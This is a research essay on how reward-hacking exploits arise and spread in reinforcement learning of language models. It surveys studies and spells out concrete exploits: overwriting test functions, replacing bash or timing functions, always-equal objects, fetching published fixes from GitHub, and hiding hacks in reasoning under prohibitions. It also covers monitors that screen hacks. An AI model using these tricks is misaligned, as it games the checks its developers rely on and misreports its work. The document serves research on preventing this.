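The arithmetic so far assumes one attempt per rollout, but a model that reasons before answering can consider several approaches in a single rollout. One rare idea written down early can also make the rest of an exploit likely. Three tokens with a probability of 0.1 per cent each appear together once in a billion rollouts if they are independent, but about once in a thousand if the first makes the other two almost certain. Reasoning can link the steps of a plan in this way, whereas a higher temperature adds random variation.

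*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) tested whether reasoning models exploit a faulty reward sooner. The researchers trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B on general chat, one that reasoned before replying and one that replied directly. Another model scored the replies, and the researchers added a bonus of half a standard deviation whenever a reply contained the word "absolutely". The table gives the share of rollouts that contained the word.

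| Training step | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

The reasoning model used the word at a lower rate at first, but its rate began rising quickly about 30 steps sooner. Each step had 512 rollouts, so at these starting rates both models should have sampled the word several times in the first step. Reasoning must therefore have sped up the growth rather than the discovery, and the experiment doesn't show how. The models also couldn't have worked out the bonus from the prompt, so this is a weak test of whether reasoning helps a model find a loophole.

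The same study suggests that reasoning changes which exploits develop. With no planted bonus, training made the model without reasoning add more bullet points, while the reasoning model showed larger increases in self-praise and in closing questions designed to keep the user talking.

A model might also shape its own exploration during training, a possibility that *Exploration Hacking* examines.

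### When the intended behaviour is the rare one

In some environments, the policy finds the exploit first and fails to sample the intended behaviour, so wider exploration does not always favour exploits.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, studied this in small grid puzzles converted to text. In Boat Race, the agent earns points for entering arrow tiles in the right direction and is meant to complete laps, but it can also earn points by stepping on and off a single arrow. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a square that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. The prompts describe neither the goal nor the rewards. The researchers train the model on one reward and use a second, hidden reward to measure the intended behaviour.

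In Boat Race, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, trained using GRPO with groups of four rollouts, found the one-arrow loop almost at once and never sampled a full lap. The 7B and 14B models ended with about 22 points of visible reward and roughly zero hidden reward. Before training, none of the models showed such a gap between the two rewards.

Several attempts to widen exploration failed. Prompting the model to try unexplored areas and question the obvious move delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor but did not prevent it. Showing the model more of its own past moves made no difference. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for being less certain, changed nothing in these two puzzles at a strength of 0.01, and at 0.1 the model produced incoherent text. *What Broke & Why* similarly reports that a uniform bonus had no stable setting. Çağatan and Zhao suggest that such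 bonuses add variation to individual tokens, whereas completing a lap requires a long series of consistent moves.

More exploration might not have solved the problem, although they describe it as a failure of exploration. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut gives more visible reward whenever the supervisor is away, so a policy that had sampled both routes would still learn to take it. In Boat Race, the two behaviours seem to give about the same reward. A much larger Qwen model that completed laps without training on the task collected about 24 points in 50 moves. If the training episodes were the same length, sampling a few laps would have done little to make GRPO favour laps over the loop.

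## How the environment puts an exploit within reach

Sampling settings affect how often the policy departs from its usual behaviour, and the training environment determines how many departures an exploit requires. With 256 rollouts per step, an exploit that requires three independent choices, each made in 1 per cent of rollouts, takes about 3,900 steps to appear on average. If one of those choices is to look for the test file and the prompt gives its location, only two remain and the average falls to about 40 steps. If the prompt also includes the file's contents, leaving only one choice, the exploit should appear within the first step or two.

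### Access, names and feedback

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how access to the tests affects cheating. They altered the unit tests in two standard sets of programming problems so that the tests contradicted the written instructions, and told the models to follow the instructions. A model could therefore pass only by cheating. The models had already finished training, so the results show how readily each one reaches an exploit but don't directly show when training would make it common.

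When GPT-5 could read and edit the tests, it passed 54 per cent of the impossible versions of one set of real software repairs. Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero across the models but also lowered their scores on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored those scores and blocked edits, but a model could still write code that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected answers, or code that returned an object that counts as equal to anything.

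How much it helps to make the test files read-only depends on how the model would otherwise cheat. On these repairs, more than 79 per cent of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder consisted of editing the tests, whereas GPT-5 and o3 used each of four methods more than 14 per cent of the time. Read-only tests can therefore remove most of one model's exploits and leave another model with several that are just as easy to reach.

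In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested several restrictions separately. Limiting access to files cut the exploit rate by 37 per cent, and separating the evaluation more strictly from the model's work cut it by 41.5 per cent. All the restrictions together lowered the rate from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent and hardly changed how often models completed the tasks. At a rate of 0.8 per cent, a training step with 256 rollouts would still produce about two exploits.

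A prompt can supply part of an exploit by naming the program that checks the answer. The LeetCode prompt that Wong and colleagues used always names run_tests() during training, so the model doesn't have to guess what to overwrite. Deng and colleagues built a second loophole on the same kind of problem. Their prompt asks for "the most minimalist" code that should pass the examples shown, and the scorer accepts code that passes only those examples, so a model can reach the exploit just by taking the prompt literally.

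Feedback between attempts can also make a model more likely to find an exploit, because the model may try something else after an honest attempt fails. In *ImpossibleBench*, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate on the impossible repairs from 33 to 38 per cent. Ten independent attempts, each with a 33 per cent chance of cheating successfully, would have raised it to 98 per cent. Evidently a model that doesn't cheat on its first attempt at a task usually doesn't cheat on later ones, so extra attempts within a rollout add much less exploration than extra rollouts on different tasks.

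Letting the models stop and flag the task for a human, as a third option, had a bigger effect. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, though Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. Feedback alone may do little to encourage hacking in training, since EleutherAI's Qwen models didn't hack readily even when given a second attempt.

Long tasks give a model time to build an exploit with many steps. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of software projects that take hours, records exploit attempts of 30 to 40 steps or more. They used 5 to 45 per cent as many tokens as honest work on the same task. But none earned reward, so GRPO would not have reinforced them. A longer path to the reward gives the policy more chances to make a mistake.

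### One trick for every task

An exploit that works on every task also becomes common faster than one that works on a single task. Suppose a training set has 100 tasks and the policy hacks each one at the same low rate. If one trick works everywhere, each success makes it more likely on all 100 tasks. If each task needs its own trick and nothing carries over, each trick is rewarded a hundredth as often and takes about a hundred times as long to become common. Most real exploits fall in between, because a habit such as looking for the expected output is useful on many tasks even when the details differ.

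*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case. In KernelBench, models write fast code for graphics processors, and the same program scores every task. This program reads the time from an ordinary Python function, which a submission can replace with one that always returns zero. The scorer then calculates an infinite speedup on any task.

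Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, tried to build environments where no such universal trick existed. They trained two large open-weight models, GPT-OSS 120B and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, on a varied collection of coding environments. Some of these were new, and others were existing environments that already had loopholes or were edited to include them. They didn't describe any exploits in the prompts, train the models on documents about hacking beforehand, or use a KL penalty.

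Yudelson and Ivanov used a curriculum to encourage exploration, changing the mix of environments during training as the models mastered some faster than others. Both models found their first exploits fairly easily. Yudelson and Ivanov contrast this with Anthropic, which reportedly struggled to get Claude to discover hacks without prompts or documents describing them. The order of training problems can also matter by itself, since Deng and colleagues found that moving from easy to hard prompts made hacking worse.

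In Yudelson and Ivanov's synthetic environment, tasks ran their tests in different ways. The only thing the tests had in common was that each was a command that returned exit code 0, the standard signal for success, if and only if the solution passed. Yudelson and Ivanov expected the models to need a different trick for different tasks. GPT-OSS instead replaced bash, the program that runs the commands, with a dummy that always returned 0, so one trick worked on every kind of test.

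Both models found a universal trick in this environment, replacing bash, but it was not the dominant exploit when training stopped. GPT-OSS most often overwrote the tests or their data, or read the expected outputs and returned them, while Kimi most often wrote the expected outputs into its code by hand. Yudelson and Ivanov think the universal trick might have become dominant in a longer run. The growth laws may explain why it spread slowly, since it earns extra reward only on tasks where the more common tricks fail to earn full reward.

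A policy may never sample the commands for an exploit, even when the environment puts that exploit only a few commands away. In SWE-Fixer, an environment of software repairs, GPT-OSS found an exploit by changing the test framework's settings to skip all the tests. Kimi never found an exploit there, although the same loophole was equally open to it. Kimi started with a lower tendency to hack, and Yudelson and Ivanov had more trouble finding good training settings for it. Either could explain the difference.

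The results for GPT-OSS show more clearly that the environment matters. The 120B model failed to learn hacking in the UK AI Security Institute's runs when its prompts gave no hints, even though the institute had first trained it on documents describing the exploits. The same model learned to hack in Yudelson and Ivanov's environments with neither hints nor documents. The two groups' training methods also differed in other ways, but the wider choice of exploits and the curriculum are plausible reasons for the different results.

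Yudelson and Ivanov also tested the trained models in unfamiliar environments. The models tried to hack much more often than before training, but they usually tried the first exploit they thought of and then stopped. In a maze task, any model that looked through the file system could find the file containing the reward function. The trained models rarely looked, but when they did, they exploited the function successfully. A small penalty on long answers during training may have discouraged this searching.

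### Hints and prohibitions

A model needs little exploration to find an exploit that its prompt describes. Khalifa and colleagues added a sentence to the Countdown prompt saying that the model could override the checking function to always return True. During training, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B then used the exploit in nearly 100 per cent of their answers. When the researchers removed the sentence at test time, the models almost stopped using the exploit, so they had learned to use it mainly when the prompt mentioned it.

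The style of the hint also matters. Golechha and colleagues at the UK institute gave the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model several kinds of hints, including complete code, detailed English descriptions and subtle suggestions. Detailed English led to hacking most consistently. Somewhat surprisingly, complete code was less effective, and the comparison doesn't show why.

They also compared six versions of the prompt, training the smaller Olmo model once with each. All six described the exploits but ended differently. The endings included a request to hack, an instruction not to, and a statement that hacking was a sign of misalignment, while one version had no added ending. The model learned to hack in all six runs, earliest when the prompt encouraged hacking and latest when it discouraged it. One run per version isn't enough to establish the exact order.

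In a larger comparison, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found the same general pattern. For *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, they trained four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters for 500 steps, using five of these framings and the same three exploits. Prohibitions delayed hacking and reduced it modestly, but every model still learned it. Almost all the submissions that passed the tests were hacks.

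The prohibitions had a stronger effect on what the models wrote in their reasoning. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B openly acknowledged its hacks in 99 per cent of cases when the prompt asked for them, but never when the prompt forbade them. Under the prohibition, it presented the hack as legitimate, or even as a way to prevent cheating, in about a fifth of cases. A developer who looks for exploits by reading the model's reasoning could therefore notice them later under a prohibition, even if their frequency rose just as fast.

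Prime Intellect found that a prohibition can instead speed up an exploit. In its experiments with a hidden reward for the word "silver", one prompt prohibited the model from writing about metals or metallic colours, without naming silver. Another allowed the model to optimise for any scoring patterns. The table gives the step at which "silver" rose above 50 per cent and stayed there, in Llama models with one and three billion parameters.

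| Added instruction | 1B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 66 |
| Do not write about metals | 41 | 53 |
| You may optimise for any scoring patterns | 51 | not within 100 steps |

Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals made related words more likely, and that small models handle "do not" poorly. A simple check would be to count how often each prompt produced "silver" before training. If the prohibition raised that initial rate, the growth laws would already predict an earlier takeoff.

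This result is weak evidence about how larger models respond to a ban on cheating. With the permission prompt, the exploit appeared earlier in one model and seemed to appear later in the other, which suggests that differences of 13 or 23 steps could be partly chance. More importantly, the prompt with the ban forbade a topic and never mentioned an exploit. The models had no information that "silver" earned a reward, so the experiment tests how words prime related words, not whether a model that recognises a loophole will follow an instruction not to use it.

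Larger models often obey instructions not to cheat, at least before further training. In *ImpossibleBench*, a stricter prompt lowered GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of problems from 92 to 1 per cent. Both prompts forbade changing the tests, but the stricter one also told the model to stop and explain if a test was wrong. With the stricter prompt, o3 still cheated in 33 per cent of cases. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) also found that forbidding hacks reduced them in all five models it tested, though not to zero.

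Some capable models are exceptions too. Rogero reproduces a table from the evaluation organisation METR in which one model hacked 80 per cent of the time under the original prompt, 70 per cent when asked not to reward hack, and 95 per cent when asked to use only methods the designer probably intended.

Training can also weaken a prohibition that works at first. Yudelson and Ivanov added a strongly worded ban on hacking partway through training. The hacking rate and the reward both fell but soon rose again, and the ban never appeared in the models' reasoning. This would be expected from the update rule, because each successful rollout that ignores the ban makes ignoring it more likely.

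Experiments on a small model can show, with little compute, that a prompt's wording affects when an exploit's rate starts to rise rapidly. They can't reliably show whether the same wording would make that rise come earlier or later in a larger model. These results are most safely used as a reason to measure an exploit's initial rate under the exact prompt that training will use.

### Exploits found in laboratory training runs

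OpenAI models have also found ways to make tests pass trivially. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) includes excerpts from these models' reasoning during training. In one excerpt that Rogero reproduces, a model raises the possibility of making a verification function always return true. In another, a model whose program keeps running out of time writes that the tests "only call main and check return", then plans to report success immediately whenever the input is empty.

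The second example combines several of these features. The model had information about what the tests checked, feedback had shown that its honest attempts were too slow, and a short change was enough to pass. Rogero cites the paper as evidence that training reinforces successful cheating. But the excerpts show only individual decisions, without the rates needed to calculate how fast the exploits spread.

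In the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team describes training a model to repair bugs in real software projects, whose public histories contain the correct repairs. Earlier work had shown that a model could find a repair by listing later changes stored in its copy of the project. Before training, the team removed the usual routes to these changes. In later stages of reinforcement learning, the model learned to reconnect the project to GitHub or download the history with other commands.

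*Maco-RL* (2026) reports similar exploits from early training and evaluation. On one task, a model used a Git command to display the published fix and then copied it. On another, it copied the required code from a folder left over from building the software. Developers can easily overlook such copies, and each one gives the policy another short route to the reward.

### Does closing a loophole prevent hacking or postpone it?

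Suppose an environment has an easy exploit that starts at a rate of 1 per cent and a harder one that starts at 0.01 per cent, and each hit raises that exploit's rate by 5 per cent. With 256 rollouts per step, adding up the waits for successive hits gives a delay of about 8 steps for the easy exploit and 820 for the harder one. Closing the easy exploit once someone finds it would therefore prevent hacking in a typical 200-step run, but only postpone it in a run of 2,000 steps.

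While the easy exploit remains open, it can also keep the policy from learning the harder one. Once nearly every rollout in a group earns full reward through the easy exploit, rollouts that use the harder one get almost no advantage. Closing the easy exploit makes the rewards unequal again, so the policy may start to learn an exploit it had already sampled many times.

At least at first, the Qwen team's experience fits the idea that hardening postpones exploits. After the new exploits appeared, the team added a rule that blocked any command containing both a link to the project and a term like "git" or "curl", and told the model that the action was prohibited. The team inspected rollouts by hand and concluded that it had effectively eliminated the hacking. This second fix covered a class of commands rather than one leak, which may explain why it lasted longer. The Qwen team is less confident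 about hardening in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which argues that some shortcuts depend on how the policy chooses to gather information. Securing the starting environment can't completely remove these shortcuts, so the team also monitors what the model does during training.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from the electronics company Xiaomi, describes a more systematic attempt. Before training, the developers had an AI agent search their coding environments for exploits, and it found many that had not appeared in earlier training. They fixed these and ran the agent again, finding further weaknesses each round, until it could no longer find a working exploit in any environment.

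The developers still checked rollouts during training, because the policy might find shortcuts that the search had missed. Their grader set the reward for confirmed hacks to zero, and the share of rollouts with confirmed hacks stayed below 2 per cent. With about 25,000 rollouts per step, an exploit that occurs in one rollout in a million would appear about once every 40 steps. At this scale it is hard to prevent the policy from ever sampling an exploit, so removing the reward from detected hacks matters a great deal. Undetected hacks would still earn reward, and the 2 per cent figure doesn't include them.

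Sometimes one fix is enough to stop reward hacking. In reinforcement learning experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, the policy learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex code that confused the model judging them. The developers added a general check on answer style and reported that it prevented further hacking. The exploit arose in search tasks that expected only one scored action, so there may have been few other ways to get the reward.

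Zhong, Segal and colleagues used finished models, with no further training, to attack the scoring programs of tasks in five benchmarks. Of 1,968 tasks, they found 323 that a model could hack, many of them through several independent exploits. One task asked the model to set up a virtual display with three screen sizes. Models passed by installing empty packages with the right names, running a fake display process, or replacing the program that lists the screen sizes with one that printed the expected answer. A check that blocked only one of these exploits would leave the other two available.

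They then used one AI agent to find exploits and another to fix them, for up to ten rounds per task. On KernelBench, the success rate of known exploits fell from 62 per cent to zero. All KernelBench tasks share a scoring program, so the same exploit can work on every task, but a single fix can also block it on all of them. On Terminal Bench, whose tasks have more varied tests, the success rate fell only from 50 to 39 per cent.

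An exploit that a small search misses can still appear early in training. On KernelBench, an agent that could read the scoring program found a way to slow down the reference solution, which made the agent's own code look 93,862 times faster. Agents that couldn't read the scoring program failed to find this exploit in all 49 of their attempts. But 49 failures are consistent with a success rate as high as 6 per cent, and at that rate a training run would find the exploit several times in its first step.

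*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test, using simulated regulations. The researchers trained a Qwen model to propose strategies under rules such as airline ticketing conditions. After each round of training, they added rules to close every loophole the model had exploited, and gave no reward to strategies that broke the new rules. In five environments, they continued for 100 rounds. The highest scores mostly came early, but the model kept finding loopholes until the end.

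Some of the later loopholes were earlier strategies reworded, so the count of loopholes overstates how many different exploits the model discovered. Liu and colleagues note that many of the added rules banned a particular description of a strategy without removing what made it work. The results are also harder to apply to code that either passes or fails a test, because another language model simulated the consequences of each strategy.

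Strengthening the penalties in the scoring rules, up to 20 times the original, delayed the first loophole but hardly changed how many historical loopholes the model eventually found. This is fairly good evidence that stronger penalties postpone the discovery of loopholes rather than prevent it.

Closing a loophole can make hacking more likely if it makes the intended task harder. Prime Intellect added a rule that no word could contain the letter "v", which the word "silver" breaks. The model came to use "silver" more readily anyway. The new rule made high scores on the visible task harder to reach, so using "silver" to get the hidden reward became the easier way to improve.

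How early a developer closes a loophole also matters, because a policy that has already learned to hack is more likely to try other exploits, as Yudelson and Ivanov's tests in unfamiliar environments showed. Rogero describes a case in 2026 in which OpenAI models exploited an internal system for more than two months. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities and continued training, and within days the models had found a new way to use the same system to communicate. Restarting from a version of the model saved before the exploit spread would remove this tendency, but the developer would have to repeat part of the training.

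## How an exploit becomes likelier before it is ever rewarded

An exploit that no rollout contains has no term in the update, but its probability can still change through the parameters it shares with other responses. For a small step with learning rate η, the change is roughly

change in ln π(e) ≈ (η/G) × (A₁ψ₁·ψₑ + … + A_Gψ_G·ψₑ)

Here π(e) is the exploit's probability, G is the number of sampled rollouts, and Aᵢ is the advantage of rollout i. Moving the parameters in direction ψᵢ makes rollout i more likely, and moving them in direction ψₑ makes the exploit more likely. The product ψᵢ·ψₑ is positive if making rollout i more likely also makes the exploit more likely. An unsampled exploit therefore becomes more likely when it resembles, in this sense, the rollouts that scored well, and less likely when it resembles those that scored badly.

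Training a neural network on honest answers can make an exploit more likely before any update has rewarded it. Suppose that an exploit needs code that runs, and that only a fifth of the model's programs run at first. Once training on honest answers has taught the model to write running code every time, the exploit works five times as often. In a policy with a separate logit for every response, by contrast, one GRPO update would multiply the probabilities of all the unsampled responses by the same factor, so none would become more likely relative to the others.

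### Habits that accompany good answers

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so a habit that tends to appear in good answers gets credit along with them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, investigated whether this affects when exploits become common. They trained Qwen3-4B on open-ended tasks. A larger model scored each answer from 0 to 1 against a list of criteria, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer had a planted feature, such as a particular word or a sentence praising the answer itself. This environment, which they call CHERRL, keeps the two scores separate so that researchers can see how much of the reward comes from the bonus.

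To measure how closely a feature goes with good work, they used the odds ratio:

OR = [P(B | T) / (1 − P(B | T))] / [P(B | not T) / (1 − P(B | not T))]

B means the answer has the feature, and T means it is a good answer, with a score above 0.5 before any bonus. If 50 of 1,000 good answers and 90 of 1,000 poor ones contain self-praise, the odds are 50/950 and 90/910, and their ratio is about 0.53. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers. Wang and colleagues calculated the ratio from the first 60 training steps.

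They defined onset as the first step at which the average bonus and the feature's share of the top-scoring answers had each passed its threshold. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds, ranging from 0.08 to 0.12 for the average bonus and from 15 to 30 per cent for the share, and used the most common result. Hacking rose sharply in six of their eight settings.

| Task | Planted feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
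|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Following instructions | Fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |

Lower odds ratios are associated with later onset. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that training for quality reinforces a feature of good answers as a side effect, but a feature of poor answers has to become more common even though that training discourages it.

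The evidence for this is thin. With only six points, a rank correlation as strong as the one in the table, about −0.83, would arise by chance roughly 6 per cent of the time. Both of the lowest ratios belong to self-praise, so anything else that makes self-praise slow to spread would produce a similar pattern. The fixed layout may have been late because it is hard to write. When told to use it, Qwen3-4B succeeded in only 66 per cent of attempts, compared with at least 95 per cent for each of the other features.

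Wang and colleagues also repeated two of the settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. They report that lower ratios still went with later onset, but in their figures the feature with the lower ratio took off first at both bonus sizes. With the bonus of 0.3, the words in health answers had a ratio of 0.79 and took off at step 133, while the layout had a ratio of 0.88 and took off at step 316. With the bonus of 1.0, the ratios were 0.87 and 0.95, and the onsets were at steps 70 and 262.

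No hacking appeared during training in the remaining two settings, blessing phrases in instruction-following and a fixed layout in health answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were initially too rare for the model to find in time. They don't give initial rates or odds ratios for either setting, so the correlation leaves out the two cases that could best separate the effect of rarity from that of association with good work.

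The experiment also can't isolate what happens before an exploit earns anything. An odds ratio can only be calculated for a feature that has already appeared, and here every appearance that the second judge noticed earned the bonus. The update rule implies that a habit can grow by accompanying good answers, but how much this changes when real exploits first appear is an open question.

### Learning what the tests accept

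Training on a task may also teach a model the abilities that an exploit depends on. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tracked three of these abilities, which they call PRIME, while training Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on competition programming problems. The reward was the fraction of tests a program passed, and the set of tests was incomplete. A program could cheat in the same three ways as in the experiment by Golechha and colleagues, by using an object that always compares as equal, exiting early or changing the test configuration. The prompt contained only the problem.

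At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model the same problems and finished solutions. They asked it whether each solution was correct, whether an incomplete set of tests would accept it, and whether and how it could pass while being wrong. Two other language models scored the replies. The researchers also looked for each ability in the network's internal activations, recorded just before the model replied. The table gives the step at which each measure passed a threshold.

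| Ability | Step, from replies | Step, from activations |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a solution is correct | 27 | 22 |
| Predicting what the tests would accept | 47 | 43 |
| Explaining how a wrong solution could pass | 103 | 96 |

Sustained hacking began at about step 164. Beigi and colleagues define its start as the point where, in two evaluations in a row, at least a quarter of rollouts pass most of the incomplete tests but almost none of the full ones.

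They combined the abilities into one score, the share of known hacks for which the model did well on all three questions. When the score was about 0.15, sustained hacking was more than 60 steps away. At 0.35 it was about 40 steps away, and at 0.55 about 20. The score also seemed to help predict later hacking better than the current hacking rate alone. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5 per cent of rollouts were hacks, the hacking rate 20 steps later was 5 per cent for those with a low score and 37 per cent for those with a high score.

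This comparison probably makes the score look more predictive than it is. A checkpoint that hacks in 4 per cent of rollouts and one that hacks in 0.1 per cent both count as "fewer than 5 per cent", but under any of the growth laws the first is much closer to takeoff. Both the score and the hacking rate rise during training, so the high-scoring checkpoints in that group are likely to be nearer 4 per cent. Comparing checkpoints with almost identical hacking rates would be a better test.

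The order of events is also less clear than it appears from the table. In an example from Beigi and colleagues, the model was already using the always-equal object to pass the tests at step 40, so it had sampled a rewarded exploit some 60 steps before the third ability reached its threshold. The abilities came before the exploit became common, but not necessarily before it first appeared. The model could have learned how hacks work from being rewarded for them.

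Another experiment bears on whether the abilities persist when hacking declines. At step 180, when about 40 per cent of rollouts were hacks, the researchers switched to a reward based on the full tests. Hacking fell to 3 per cent, but the combined score stayed near 0.73. They restored the flawed reward 80 steps later, and sustained hacking returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Beigi and colleagues see the persistent score as consistent with this quick rebound. But a policy that hacks in 3 per cent of rollouts is already past the slow part of the curve, so the growth laws would predict a fast return whether or not the model had retained the abilities.

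The most direct evidence that hacking uses these abilities is that hacking fell by 26 percentage points when the researchers deleted the corresponding directions from the activations. Accuracy on coding problems that involved no tests fell only from 61 to 59 per cent. Deleting the directions also turned some partly correct solutions into failures, so the directions affect more than cheating.

Greater ability to hack doesn't always lead to more hacking. Among the models compared in a separate set of runs, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest combined score, 0.82, but ended up hacking in 48 per cent of rollouts. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.78 and hacked in 65 per cent.

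### Near-exploits

An exploit can become more likely even when no successful use of it contributes to an update. In the LeetCode experiments of *Steering RL Training*, a monitor with access to the real tests flagged every successful hack, and the researchers left the flagged rollouts out of training. Attempts to replace the test function still became more common, and the trained models hacked in 0.9 per cent of their answers to the test problems, compared with about zero for the original model.

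Wong and colleagues had expected a perfect monitor to prevent hacking completely. They suggest that screening out hacks leaves related behaviours in place, which can promote hacking indirectly. The obvious candidate is writing a correct solution and adding a test function to it. This earns full reward legitimately, the monitor doesn't flag it, and it differs from a hack only in that the solution works.

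The screening may even have made this near-exploit more common. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 rollouts include a test function that approves anything, and that 20 per cent of solutions are correct whether or not the rollout includes such a function. Of those 100 rollouts, the monitor removes the 80 with wrong solutions and keeps the 20 with correct ones.

| Rollouts | Before screening | Share correct | After screening | Share correct |
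|---|---|---|---|---|
| With own test function | 100 | 20% | 20 | 100% |
| Without | 900 | 20% | 900 | 20% |

Before screening, writing a test function did not correlate with success. Among the rollouts that remain, it predicts success perfectly, so GRPO reinforces it. Once the model often writes test functions, every failed solution that includes one is a hack.

This would also explain why penalties worked better. When Wong and colleagues kept the flagged rollouts but lowered each one's reward by the amount given for a correct answer, hacking stayed at about zero. In the example, the 80 hacks would then count as failures, so writing a test function would again be unrelated to success.

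Wong and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations and penalised the rollouts it flagged. None of these runs learned to hack, although the classifier was right only 80 per cent of the time during training. When they instead used the real tests to flag hacks and flipped labels until the monitor was 90 per cent accurate, one run in three learned to hack. They suggest that the classifier may have worked better because it reacts to precursors of hacking. Another possibility is that flipped labels let some hacks through at random, however blatant they are, and a few rewarded hacks can be enough for the model to learn to hack.

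In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues found a similar effect in supervised fine-tuning. They gave a model coding problems with a system prompt that encouraged hacking, kept only the answers that did not hack, and fine-tuned models on 146 of these with the system prompt removed. GPT-4o hacked more afterwards. Of the reasoning traces that preceded the answers, 50 per cent mentioned a test case and 32 per cent stated an intention to pass the tests, so the training apparently reinforced a way of thinking that is close to hacking.

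The same data made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which both started with high hacking rates, hack less. One commenter on the post plausibly suggested that near-exploits mainly raise the hacking rate of a model that seldom considers hacking, while honest final answers lower the rate of a model that already hacks often. If so, near-exploits matter most for the rare exploits whose onset is hardest to predict.

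### Accidents before plans

An exploit can first appear without any apparent plan. EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on examples of exploits and, at several points during the training, searched the model's reasoning behind each successful exploit for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass".

| Checkpoint | Successful exploits | No such words | Median position of the first such word |
|---|---|---|---|
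| 6 | 4 | 75% | 99% of the way through |
| 15 | 56 | 62.5% | 74% |
| 44 | 192 | 16.7% | 41% |

Most of the early exploits followed innocent reasoning that happened to produce code the flawed checker accepted. For example, one of EleutherAI's checkers automatically passes any test that takes more than a tenth of a second, so a slow program can pass by accident. The group left this type of exploit out of its main analyses because poor code triggered it so often, but a checker of this kind would reward the same accident in a real training run.

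The first row is based on only four exploits, and a word search will miss a plan that doesn't use the searched words. More importantly, these checkpoints come from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copied examples of exploits and received no reward for its own attempts. The shift from accidental to deliberate exploits may happen differently in reinforcement learning.

Beigi and colleagues observed a comparable shift in reinforcement learning, using a fixed set of hacks. At step 40, the model treated 82 per cent of them as correct solutions in its reasoning and acknowledged that 11 per cent were wrong. By step 200, these figures were 14 and 74 per cent. The model began using the always-equal object while describing it as a proper way to match the target. It wrote only later that the object would pass the tests without solving the problem.

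An accidental exploit needs only ordinary errors, so its initial rate may be much higher than a deliberate one's. If both earn the same reward, the accidental version will usually appear first. Reinforcing it also makes the deliberate version more likely, because both produce similar code. A developer who estimates the initial rate by searching for stated intentions to cheat would therefore miss the accidental exploits that start the process.

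### Stepping stones

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known case of a policy learning the steps of an exploit separately, for other reasons. The OpenAI team trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. At each moment, the hiders gained a point if all of them were out of sight and lost one otherwise, while the seekers received the opposite score. The hiders also had time to prepare before the seekers could move. The agents received no reward for touching the boxes and ramps, but they learned to use them in a regular order.

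| Strategy | Games played, in millions |
|---|---|
| Hiders build shelters out of boxes | 25 |
| Seekers use ramps to climb in | 100 |
| Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | 110 |
| Seekers ride on top of boxes to reach the shelter | 380 |
| Hiders lock all the boxes first | later |

The box-riding depended on a quirk that was in the simulation from the first game. Agents moved by applying a force to themselves, even when they were not on the ground, so an agent that stood on a box and held on to it could carry the box along. The researchers had expected locked ramps to be the last stage, and Quanta Magazine reports that they did not foresee the box-riding. Packt Hub lists other surprises, including hiders that exploited the contact physics to remove ramps from the arena. OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* remarks that agents quite often exploit the environment or its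 physics in unintended ways.

To ride a box into a shelter, a seeker had to bring the box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and steer. An untrained agent would rarely do all this by chance. A seeker needed far fewer unusual actions to do it if it already climbed ramps and the hiders always left the ramps at the edge.

The delay has a second possible cause. Until the hiders began to lock the ramps, a seeker could use a ramp to get in, so riding a box offered little extra reward. The hiders' defence may have raised the value of the exploit as well as its probability, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

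One result suggests that shared skills play a role. In the main experiments, hiders and seekers used the same network parameters. When each agent had its own parameters, the agents still reached all six stages (the five in the table and an earlier stage of running and chasing), but they needed more games. This could be because moving objects as a hider helps an agent move them as a seeker, or simply because a shared network learns from every agent's experience.

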